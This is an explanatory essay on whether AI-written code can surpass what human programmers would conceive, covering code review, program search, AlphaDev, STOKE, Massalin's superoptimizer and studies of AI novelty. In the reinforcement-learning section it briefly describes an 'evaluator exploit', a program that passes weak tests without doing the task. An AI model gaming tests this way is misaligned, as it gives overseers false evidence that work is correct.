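# Whether AI-written code can go beyond what human programmers would have conceived, and how it is verified

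## How machines write programs and how people normally check them

AI systems now write computer programs, some of which are faster or shorter than anything people had written for the same task. Engineers use some of these programs without being able to explain how they work. This raises the questions of whether AI-written code can go beyond what a human programmer would have conceived, and how anyone can establish that it is correct. Going "beyond" can mean that the code is better than human code, that nobody expected its method, or that people find it hard to understand, and a program can have any one of these properties without the others. Most methods of checking code were developed for programs that people wrote, before AI systems began writing them.

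### One small program

A function that puts three numbers in order is enough to introduce the main ideas. In Python, a widely used programming language, a programmer might write it like this:

```
def sort3(a, b, c):
    if b < a: a, b = b, a
    if c < b: b, c = c, b
    if b < a: a, b = b, a
    return a, b, c
```

Each of the three middle lines compares two neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. This text is source code, the form in which people write and read programs. A processor cannot run it directly, so another program has to translate it into machine code, a string of numbers that stand for elementary instructions. For languages such as C++, that program is a compiler. On an ordinary desktop processor, one swap line can become four instructions: copy *a*, compare *b* with *a*, then make two moves that take effect only if *b* was smaller. Registers, the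 processor's few built-in storage slots, replace the names *a*, *b* and *c*.

Compilers also speed code up as they translate it, using standard transformations that don't change the result. For example, to put a zero in a register on Intel-type chips, a compiler will often exclusive-or the register with itself instead of loading the constant 0. This always gives zero and takes a shorter instruction. Hardly any programmers read this output, so people have long run code that they never looked at, but they could read the source and they trusted the compiler.

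To judge whether sort3 is right, someone has to write a specification, which states what the function must do in words, tests or logic. The specification for sort3 has two parts: the three outputs must be in non-decreasing order, and they must be the same three numbers that went in. The second part is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returns 0, 0, 0 would meet the specification.

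A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. The six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 are an obvious set of tests, and sort3 passes all six. But if each number is a 32-bit integer, a common size, there are 2^96 possible inputs, or about 8 × 10^28. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 2.5 trillion years. A mathematical proof can cover them all at once, and a proof checker can confirm it. The checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules.

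The other everyday check is code review. A programmer who wants to change a shared code base opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can see. Someone other than the author reads it, perhaps asks for revisions, and approves it before it is merged. A reviewer of sort3 might reason that the first two swap lines move the largest number to the right-hand end, wherever it started, and that the last swap line then orders the other two. This takes a few seconds and covers all 2^96 inputs without running the code. By reading the code, the reviewer can also work out which tests would be enough, which nobody could know from test results alone. Since the function only compares numbers and moves them, it handles all inputs with the same pattern of larger, smaller and equal in the same way, so it is enough to test the six orderings without ties and the seven patterns with ties.

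### Prediction and search

Machines produce programs in two basic ways, and they differ in where the ideas come from.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every fragment that might come next. Developers train it on huge collections of text, including published source code. At each point in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the fragment a person actually wrote and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that fragment more probable. To generate a program, a user supplies an opening, such as the first line of sort3 and a comment on its purpose. The software picks a next fragment according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

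Many people have published short sorting functions, so the likely continuations are what those people wrote, such as swap lines like those above or a call to Python's built-in sorting command. Nothing in the procedure runs or checks the program. A model with only this training tends to write familiar code, though it can still combine familiar pieces into a function that nobody has written before.

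Program search needs no human examples. It produces many candidate programs, runs and scores each one with an automatic procedure called an evaluator, and keeps the best. Suppose every step of a program compares the numbers in two of the three places and swaps them if the larger is on the left. There are three such steps (left and middle, middle and right, left and right), which gives 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 programs of one to three steps. When an evaluator runs each program on the six orderings, six programs sort them all, and all six are three steps long. One of them is the function above. Another begins by comparing the two outer numbers, which is less obvious but works just as well. The two-step program that leaves out the function's last swap line sorts four of the six orderings.

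In this case, a short argument confirms that the search missed no shorter program. Two comparisons have only four possible combined outcomes, too few to tell six orderings apart. But the search itself kept six programs based only on their scores, and no explanation for any of them exists until a person works one out.

A machine can try every possible program only when the programs are very short. If each position in a program can hold any of 100 instructions, there are 10^30 possible programs of fifteen instructions. Systems that search for programs instruction by instruction, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, which looked for faster sorting routines, need some way to limit the search to promising candidates.

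### Proposal and evaluation in a loop

A language model can supply that guidance. It has learned what working code looks like, so it rarely proposes nonsense, and an evaluator checks its proposals, which prediction alone does not do. The model receives a current program, its score and a request for something better, and returns a changed version. For sort3, it might replace a swap with instructions that compute the smaller and the larger number directly. The evaluator runs the new version, discards it if any answer is wrong, and times it if all are right. The fastest versions go into a pool from which the software draws programs for the next requests, and the cycle may run thousands of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works broadly this way. People supply the goal, the evaluator and usually a starting program, but they need not supply the method.

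Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on each of its new Claude models. Staff give Claude some code that trains a small AI system and ask for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

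That comparison is with one person's working day, so it doesn't show what a team of specialists could do with the same code in a month. A ratio of running times also can't show whether anyone would have found the methods surprising. The result does support the claim that the loop can make large improvements once people have set the goal and the measure.

So far only the pool of programs has improved, while the model has stayed the same. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model. Suppose a model writes four versions of sort3, and the evaluator scores each by the fraction of orderings it sorts correctly. The scores are 1, 1, 2/3 and 0, so the average is 2/3. In one common form of the method, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers in proportion to the difference between each program's score and the average. The two correct versions (+1/3 each) become more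 probable, the version that scored 0 (−2/3) becomes less probable, and the version that scored 2/3 contributes nothing to the adjustment. In symbols, if *R* is a program's score, *R̄* is the average and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the program, the adjustment is proportional to the sum of (*R* − *R̄*) ∇log *p* over the four attempts. The gradient ∇log *p* is the direction of change in the model's numbers that increases the program's probability fastest.

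After enough training of this sort, the model produces code that tends to score well rather than simply predicting what a person would have typed. Its output depends less on human examples, which is one reason to expect that machine-written code might depart from human habits. The output also depends on the evaluator, including its flaws. If the only tests for sort3 are the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, a program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 passes every test. A program like this, which scores well through a weakness in the tests without doing the task, is an evaluator exploit.

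### How much code AI now writes

By late 2026 AI was writing a large part of new code, although nobody had measured the share across the industry. Much of it comes from agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. On GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures count pull requests regardless of their quality.

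Figures from individual companies are higher. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October 2024 the share was a little over a quarter, according to Google's chief executive, whom *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which reports on the company's share prospectus. Before February 2025, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits.

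Outside the large companies, the picture is patchier. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and commits (saved changes) that name an agent as co-author, in 12,794 projects created after August 2025. They found traces in about 72% of these projects, compared with 26% of an older set. This is probably an undercount, because an agent's work may leave no trace. But a project can use an agent without AI writing most of its code. When they compared projects by programming language, the median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30% in the newer projects and 10% in the older ones.

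The share of code written by AI depends on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% and estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines Anthropic merged. Counting all useful code, including scripts run once and discarded, the share was probably closer to 90%. The volume of code is also a poor measure of its value. According to prospectus figures reported by Europa Press, the amount of code per Anthropic engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times its 2024 daily average. When the multiple was 8, in the second quarter, Anthropic said that it almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

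### What review takes for granted

Ordinary code review assumes, usually without stating it, that the author can explain the code and the reviewer can follow it. Whoever wrote sort3 by hand had something like the argument about the largest number in mind and could explain it to a reviewer. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it. Teams also learned how their system fitted together by reading each other's changes.

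An AI author complicates this because the person who submits the code may not have chosen its method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Some submitters no longer write code at all. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (January 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads that coding agent, had written none for more than two months. A reviewer can ask the model instead and will usually get a fluent answer, but that answer is also generated text and may not match what the code does, so the reviewer still has to check it against the code.

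Reviewers also have a lot of code to read. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms, using differences in when they adopted AI tools to separate the tools' effect from other trends. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but less of that gain than expected reached the firms' output because review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some teams seem to have responded by reading less. Osmani cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high AI use. Faros, as Osmani notes, sells products in this market, so the exact number deserves some caution.

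None of this makes AI-written code unreadable in general, since a model that has learned from human code mostly writes in human idioms. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff, though not all, thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly level with it by mid-2026. The assumption behind review is less safe when programs are selected by a score, because readability doesn't affect the selection unless someone includes it in the score. A reader can work out the missing reason for a three-step sorting program in a minute, but a thousand-step program may have no reason short enough for a person to follow.

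## What it means for code to exceed what a programmer would have conceived

People who say that a program goes beyond human programming may mean that it is better than the best human code, that experts did not expect it, or that people cannot understand it even with the code in front of them. They sometimes also claim that people could not have found it with any realistic amount of effort.

Any one of these four claims can be true when the other three are false. For example, suppose a machine tries 500 values for a setting that controls how a program divides up its data, and one of them makes the program 3% faster than any version a person has written. The result beats the best human code, but every expert expected tuning to help, a person could have run the same trials in a day, and anyone can understand the setting.

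A program can also be merely unexpected. To sort three whole numbers, it could find the smallest and the largest and subtract both from the total to get the middle one. A reviewer used to swaps might not expect this, but the method is easy to think of, easy to follow and no faster. Another program could sort three whole numbers between 0 and 999 by looking up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the billion possible inputs. Nobody could write out that table by hand, but the idea is obvious, the program is easy to understand, and three swaps do the job better. People also write plenty of code that nobody can understand. A payroll system that dozens of programmers have patched for thirty years may be incomprehensible without being fast or having any surprising parts.

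### A working definition

The billion-entry table is out of reach only for someone without a computer. With one, a short script can fill it in. A claim about what people would have conceived therefore has to state which people, with what tools and how much time. The following working definition, which does not come from the literature, builds that in:

A program exceeds what a specified group of programmers would have conceived with a specified amount of effort if it performs better than their best program and they would almost certainly not have come up with its approach.

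The definition leaves understanding out, so a program can meet it even if everyone grasps the method as soon as they see it.

A program can exceed what one engineer would have conceived and still be well within the reach of the profession, so the size of the group matters a lot. If one programmer has a chance *r* of finding an approach in a week, the chance that at least one of *n* programmers working independently finds it in that time is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. When *r* is 1 in 10,000, a single programmer will almost certainly miss the approach, but a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance of finding it.

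Whether a programmer would have conceived an approach depends on how specifically the approach is described. Even a routine thousand-line program is extremely improbable if the exact text has to match, but few programs are improbable when described only as "some loops and some arithmetic". The sensible level of detail is probably the one a programmer would use to explain the method to a colleague. Researchers should fix this level before they make the comparison, because otherwise they can choose one that gives the answer they want.

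Some researchers have tried to measure novelty at roughly this level. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) describes a test that gives a model the same programming problem repeatedly and bans one more technique each time, for example loops, then if statements, then sorting. As *CreativityPrism* (2025) explains, the novelty score is the proportion of techniques in the model's solution that no human solution in a historical collection used. This makes the comparison group explicit, but the people in it worked without the bans, because collecting new solutions under the same restrictions would have been expensive. Someone who could not use a loop might well have chosen the same technique as the model, so a technique that counts as novel may be one that people would have used under the same bans.

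Routine compiler output is a useful test of the definition. A compiler translates a large program into a sequence of machine instructions that no person would have typed, and most programmers could not write equally fast code by hand. But compiler engineers chose the transformations, such as clearing a register by exclusive-or, and would almost certainly produce those approaches themselves, so the output does not exceed what they would have conceived. It does exceed what programmers who have never learned machine code would have conceived, but that comparison is not very informative. Massalin's superoptimizer is a harder case because it searched through instruction sequences directly.

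### Move 37

The most famous example of a machine doing something people supposedly would not have thought of comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. After the match, Google estimated that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game.

That figure came from AlphaGo itself. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, developers first showed the system thousands of expert games to teach it how people play, then had it play versions of itself. One of its two neural networks proposed moves, much as a language model proposes the next fragment of text, and the other predicted the winner. To choose a move, AlphaGo looked ahead through many possible continuations. It combined the chance that a human would play each move with an estimate of how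 good the move was. That estimate came partly from the second network and partly from fast simulated games. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the estimate for move 37 must have been very high to outweigh such a low probability that a human would play it.

Move 37 seems to have been a good move as well as an improbable one. KataGo, a later Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015, said in a comment on Google Arts & Culture that he thought no experienced player would have chosen it. So move 37 probably meets the definition relative to one professional at the board with limited time.

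It is much less clear that it does so relative to the whole profession. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a human did play it. Moves this unlikely needn't be rare in total. If a position offers 200 moves that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a player will choose one of them 2% of the time. Nobody knows what a hundred professionals would have found if they had spent a month studying the position before move 37.

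The comparison group also needs a date, because people learn. Google DeepMind notes that players of all levels have examined these two moves ever since. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one, with a handicap that Lantz's *go lives* describes as roughly one extra move at the start. Although the handicap made the match uneven, the result suggests that a comparison with the best human players of 2016 may not hold for those of 2026.

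### Can a machine originate anything?

Some arguments, if they worked, would rule out in advance that any program could meet the definition. The oldest goes back to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. In her words, it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to perform. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

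1. A machine does only what its program orders.
2. The people who wrote the program knew how to order everything that it does.
3. Whatever people know how to order, they have already conceived.
4. So a machine never produces anything that people had not already conceived.

The problem is that "know how to order" is ambiguous. Someone who writes the search through 39 small sorting programs knows the procedure exactly, but learns which six programs survive only by running it. If the phrase covers only the procedure, the second premise is true and the third is false, because people can order a search without having conceived what it will find. If it also covers the results, the second premise is false. Turing (1950) attributed the mistake to the common assumption that as soon as we think of a fact, we also think of all its consequences.

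Turing also considered two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be sure their own original work was not simply the result of what they had been taught, or of following well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never take people by surprise, and he replied that machines frequently surprised him.

The second of these replies is true but proves little. Turing admitted that he was often surprised because he had calculated in a hurry, and surprise that comes from carelessness is weak evidence about the machine. He also described a small program he had set up on a computer in Manchester, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. Turing had written this program himself, so a program's unpredictability is no evidence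 that nobody could have conceived the program.

The part of Lovelace's objection that still stands is mostly about credit. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* lists several common reasons for denying that computers can be creative, including the view that the creativity is really the programmer's, but sets that view aside to ask what computers can produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), some philosophers hold that only an agent can create, so a snowflake with a new and beautiful shape is not creative. Duede's *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* reports general agreement that brute force and luck don't count as creativity either. Even if all of this is right, a mindless search might still find a program that no programmer would have written, without anyone having to call the search creative.

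### Can a model trained on human code only recombine it?

A newer argument, specific to language models, starts from their training on human text. This training favours common continuations and, as *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) points out, affects the content of the output as well as its form. The argument then adds that such a model can only recombine pieces of human work, and that the result stays within what people would have conceived.

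This last premise is the weakest. Every program for a given processor, including those nobody has thought of yet, combines the same limited set of instructions. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas among the three main forms of creativity, with examples such as the comparison of an atom to the solar system. Knowing that the parts are familiar doesn't settle whether people would have arrived at the combination, which is what matters.

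A model may also be able to do more than recombine human work when it is part of a larger system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that systems which include search, evaluation or selection can reach areas that are rare in the human record or hard for people to search unaided. Its clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no human games but is not a language model. A coding model that keeps learning from an evaluator's scores falls between AlphaGo Zero and a model trained only on human work, because it starts from human code and then learns to produce whatever scores well.

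Still, human examples do pull a model towards familiar ideas. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) describes small models whose developers left a topic, dental hygiene, out of the training text. The models' ideas about dental hygiene scored as significantly more novel than those of ordinary models of the same size, but significantly less feasible. The models were too small to have much general ability, so this result only hints at how large ones would behave. It does fit the idea that unfamiliar proposals are easy to produce and that the difficulty lies in finding the few that work, which is the evaluator's job.

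Volume can also help. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites a study of 31,076 creators in which the share of works with a historically new idea fell, but the total range of ideas grew because the creators made more works. A system that usually proposes ordinary programs could still find an extraordinary one if it makes a million proposals and has a reliable way to sort them.

### Could a person have written it anyway?

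A person can type out a program without conceiving it, just as they can copy a poem in a language they can't read. One objection is that a person could have written any program, because every program is a finite text and a person could in principle write any finite text. That argument is sound, but it only concerns what a person could type.

"In principle" also leaves out the work of finding the right text among the wrong ones. There are 10^30 possible fifteen-instruction programs. If all eight billion people each wrote a different one every second, they would need about 4 trillion years to write them all. This is why the definition includes a budget.

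A better version of the objection that a person could have done it draws on the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a long list of cases. Duede notes that people could in principle have checked the cases by hand, given untold amounts of time, and treats the computer's work as ordinary human mathematics in mechanical form. That seems right, because Appel and Haken had worked out the list and the reason for checking it. Duede contrasts this with a later system in which a language model and an evaluator found a large cap set, a kind of mathematical pattern, and only the evaluator contained mathematical knowledge specific to the problem. In that case, the objection has to mean that a person could have found the idea, which is much harder to establish.

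### How to test what people would have found

We can't observe what programmers would have conceived without AI, so evidence that code exceeds it is always indirect. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Newton's calculus, which was psychologically creative even if Leibniz invented it first. Likewise, a model might reinvent a programming trick that someone published in 1975 but that was not in its training data. The trick would be new to the model, but it would not go beyond what people have conceived, because someone had already thought of it.

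Historical novelty is therefore necessary but far from enough. Programmers write code every day that nobody has written before, and most of it is unsurprising.

The natural first test is to search for earlier human work. Finding some settles the question, unless people dispute whether the two methods are really the same, as they did with AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result. A failed search is weaker evidence, since a lot of clever code sits in private repositories and nobody writes papers about it.

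A long period without human progress is more persuasive, provided that people were trying. A record that has stood for fifty years because nobody cared about it is hardly evidence at all. Even repeated failure is limited evidence. Suppose people put the same effort into a problem every year for fifty years and fail. Someone who started with no idea how hard the problem was could apply Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from past successes and failures, and would still estimate about an even chance of success in the next fifty years.

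Experts' predictions can be better evidence if researchers collect them before anyone sees the machine's answer, because hindsight can't yet make the method look obvious. Researchers might ask the experts which approaches they would try, or give them the problem and a fixed amount of time. If 30 experts try and none finds the approach, the chance for each expert could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 experts with the same result. AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000 was in effect a prediction of this kind, though it came from a model of human players rather than the players themselves.

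Independent rediscovery is evidence against the claim that a program goes beyond what programmers would have conceived. If someone who has never seen the program comes up with the same approach, the chance of conceiving it was evidently not close to zero for a group that includes that person. But good methods spread quickly, so it soon becomes hard to find a competent programmer who hasn't heard of them. Rediscovery by another machine, such as KataGo's choice of move 37, is evidence that the approach is good, but not much evidence about whether people would have found it.

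### What happened when experts judged novelty

The easiest test is to ask experts how novel something looks, but two linked studies of research ideas suggest that this can mislead. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one research idea each. A system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, which all concerned new ways of prompting language models. Another model rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones came from the AI system.

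On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Feasibility scores did not differ significantly. The study did not compare AI ideas with the best that people can do. 37 of the 49 writers had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers as evidence that an idea was not new.

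The AI ideas also resembled one another. The system generated 4,000 for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, so the ideas had a high average rating for novelty but covered a narrow range. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines this problem by comparing the whole distribution of AI ideas with the ideas in published papers.

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher was randomly assigned an AI idea or a human idea on a topic they preferred, spent about 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. Experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

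| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead, but their lead was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, but doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often had to assume that a method would succeed. Afterwards they could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements they had overlooked in the proposals.

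The drop in novelty scores is the strangest result, because trying out an idea can't change whether someone had it before. The human ideas kept almost exactly the same novelty score, so harsher reviewers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The original ratings probably reflected, in part, how the proposals read.

Both studies used a 2024 model and covered a narrow kind of research, so they are a poor guide to what late-2026 models can come up with. Their lesson about judging novelty from a description is less likely to be out of date. There is more evidence about a program that has been through an evaluator than about an untested research proposal, because someone has already run the program and measured the result. Its score can show that it beats the best human code, but the claim that nobody would have thought of its approach needs separate evidence.

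## Programs found by searching through instructions

Systems that searched directly through processor instructions were finding short programs that surprised experts decades before language models existed. They used existing code mainly to define the task, so their results show what search can do without the patterns that a model learns from human code.

### A sign function in four instructions

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. On the Motorola 68020, a processor from the 1980s, most programmers would have compared the number with zero and jumped to a different part of the program depending on the answer. That usually took eight instructions, though clever programmers could manage with six, as Massalin reported in *Superoptimizer* (1987). A standard compiler needed nine. Massalin's superoptimizer, a program that searches for the shortest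 instruction sequence computing a given function, found a version with four. Here it is in assembly, the text form of machine code, with a note on each line:

```
add.l   d0,d0     ; d0 = d0 + d0
subx.l  d1,d1     ; d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l  d0        ; d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l  d1,d1     ; d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

The input starts in register d0 and the answer ends up in d1. The program uses the carry flag instead of comparisons or jumps. This flag is a bit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows the register's 32 bits or a subtraction borrows, and 0 otherwise. The processor stores a negative number by adding 2^32 to it, so −5 is stored as 2^32 − 5. The top bit of every negative number is therefore 1, and doubling the number moves that bit into the carry flag.

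| After | Input 5 | Input −5 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 |
| subx | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 |
| addx | d1 = 1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 |

The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, so d1 becomes −1 if the input was negative and 0 if it wasn't. The third instruction puts a number in d0 that the program never uses, but it also changes the carry flag, which is now 1 unless the input was zero. The last instruction adds d1 and the carry to d1, which gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for a negative input, 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive one and 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 for zero.

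The program is correct and very short, but even with this explanation, a careful reader could easily accept it for a slightly wrong reason, because one case is easy to miss. Doubling the most negative number, −2^31, leaves 0 in d0, just as doubling zero does. Massalin describes the third instruction as setting the carry only when d0 is nonzero. If that were right, the program would return −2 for this input. It returns −1 because the third instruction also subtracts the carry left by the second, and 0 − 0 − 1 requires a borrow, which sets the carry. Massalin's listed tests for this function, −1000, 0, 456 and then every number from −1024 to 1024, don't include this case.

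The search tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, and stopped at the first one that matched the original program. An early version compared logical formulas and got through about 40 programs per second, which limited it to three instructions. Running the candidates on test inputs instead raised the speed to 50,000 per second. With only ten kinds of instruction, there are 10^12 sequences of length twelve, even before choosing registers, and testing them all at that speed would take 231 days. Massalin therefore discarded every sequence containing a wasteful fragment, such as copying X to Y and then Y back to X, since no shortest program can contain one. With this filter, the search reached twelve instructions in several hours. Massalin checked the results by hand and had not yet found an incorrect one.

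Four instructions are better than six if the aim is a short program. The evidence that programmers would not have thought of the method is weaker, because it rests on Massalin's account of how they usually wrote the function, not on an experiment. People could also learn from the results. The first two instructions also appear in the shortest jump-free program for absolute value, and Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms. Granlund and Kenner brought the technique to a widely used compiler in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992). A programmer who knows the idioms might well write the sign function this way, so the case that the four-instruction program goes beyond what people would have conceived is stronger for a typical programmer in 1987 than for a specialist today.

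### Random search for longer programs

Trying every sequence stops working at about a dozen instructions. STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) described in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, makes random changes instead. It might replace an operation, change one of the values that an instruction uses, swap two instructions, or replace or remove a whole instruction. It then calculates a cost:

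cost = incorrectness + estimated running time

To measure incorrectness, STOKE runs the candidate and the original program on the same test inputs, usually 32, and counts the output bits that differ. It adds penalties for errors such as reading memory that the program shouldn't touch. It estimates running time from how long each instruction usually takes.

STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, STOKE accepts it with probability e^(−0.1Δ), which is 37% for an increase of 10 and less than 1% for an increase of 50. Accepting some of these changes helps the search move past programs that no single change can improve.

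Counting bits also gives credit for partly correct programs, so the search can build a correct program piece by piece. Schkufza and colleagues found that giving almost full credit for a correct value in the wrong register helped a great deal. Without this, the search did only slightly better than random guessing in the same amount of time.

The main example was a routine from the encryption library OpenSSL for Montgomery multiplication, a method for fast arithmetic on very large numbers. An early version of STOKE, which started from unoptimized compiler output, consistently matched the compiler gcc at its highest standard optimization setting but rarely matched expert code. Compilers improve a program through small steps that each keep it correct, and no series of such steps led to the best program, because it used a different method. A search starting from the old program would have had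 to build the new one alongside it, making the code slower and slower until it could delete the old one.

Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The first started from random instructions and searched only for correct programs, and the second made those programs faster. The result had 11 instructions and ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's version. gcc's version used four multiplications and combined the results, while STOKE's used a single instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and gives the full 128-bit answer. An automatic prover checked that the new program was equivalent to the original.

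The 1.6 figure compares STOKE's program with a compiler's output. The program was only slightly faster than the assembly that experts had written by hand for OpenSSL, and a programmer could find the multiplication instruction in the processor's manual. This is good evidence that search can beat skilled people by a small margin, but not evidence that they would never have thought of the method.

Programs found by search aren't always harder to read than human-written ones. One of STOKE's tests was a function from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of programming tricks, that changes *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. The book's version combines the values with bit operations, which makes sense on processors that lack conditional moves, and gcc translated it literally. STOKE found a five-line version that makes the obvious comparisons and moves the right value into place.

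The method fails when a wrong program's output is almost right. For example, rounding a number up to the next power of two gives a number with a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit on each test. Starting from random instructions, STOKE could not find a correct program for this task or for two others among the 25 from the book. It also couldn't change loops, and on a task that needed one, its program was slower than gcc's.

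### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Google DeepMind (2023) announced that its AlphaDev system, by searching through instructions, had found short sorting routines that surpassed those scientists and engineers had refined for decades. Larger sorting programs call these routines repeatedly.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing assembly code as a single-player game in which an AI system, AlphaDev, adds one instruction to the end of a program each turn. Its input is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. The reward depends on how correct the outputs are and on either the program's length or its measured running time.

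AlphaDev builds on AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo. It chooses instructions much as AlphaGo chose moves, but its neural network predicts a program's correctness and speed instead of the winner of a game. The network trains on AlphaDev's own completed attempts at writing a program, without any human sorting programs. Training took at most two days on specialized chips.

Mankowitz and colleagues compared the resulting programs with human benchmarks:

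| Task | Human benchmark (instructions) | AlphaDev (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 |
| Sort exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 items | 33 | 21 |
| Sort up to 4 items | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 items | 115 | 63 |

The human program for sorting three items has 18 instructions: three to load the numbers from memory, four for each of three compare-and-swap steps, and three to store the results. Suppose the numbers are *a*, *b* and *c*, and the program first puts *b* and *c* in order, so that *b* ≤ *c*. It then compares *a* with *c* and puts the smaller of the two, *m*, in a new register, while the old register still holds *a*. After the last step, the old register must hold the smaller of *m* and *b*.

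In this step, the human version copies *m* into the old register, then overwrites that register with *b* if *b* is no larger than *m*. AlphaDev's version leaves out the copy. If *b* overwrites the register, its earlier contents don't matter. If *b* doesn't overwrite it, then *m* < *b* ≤ *c*, so *m* isn't *c* and must be *a*, which is already in the register.

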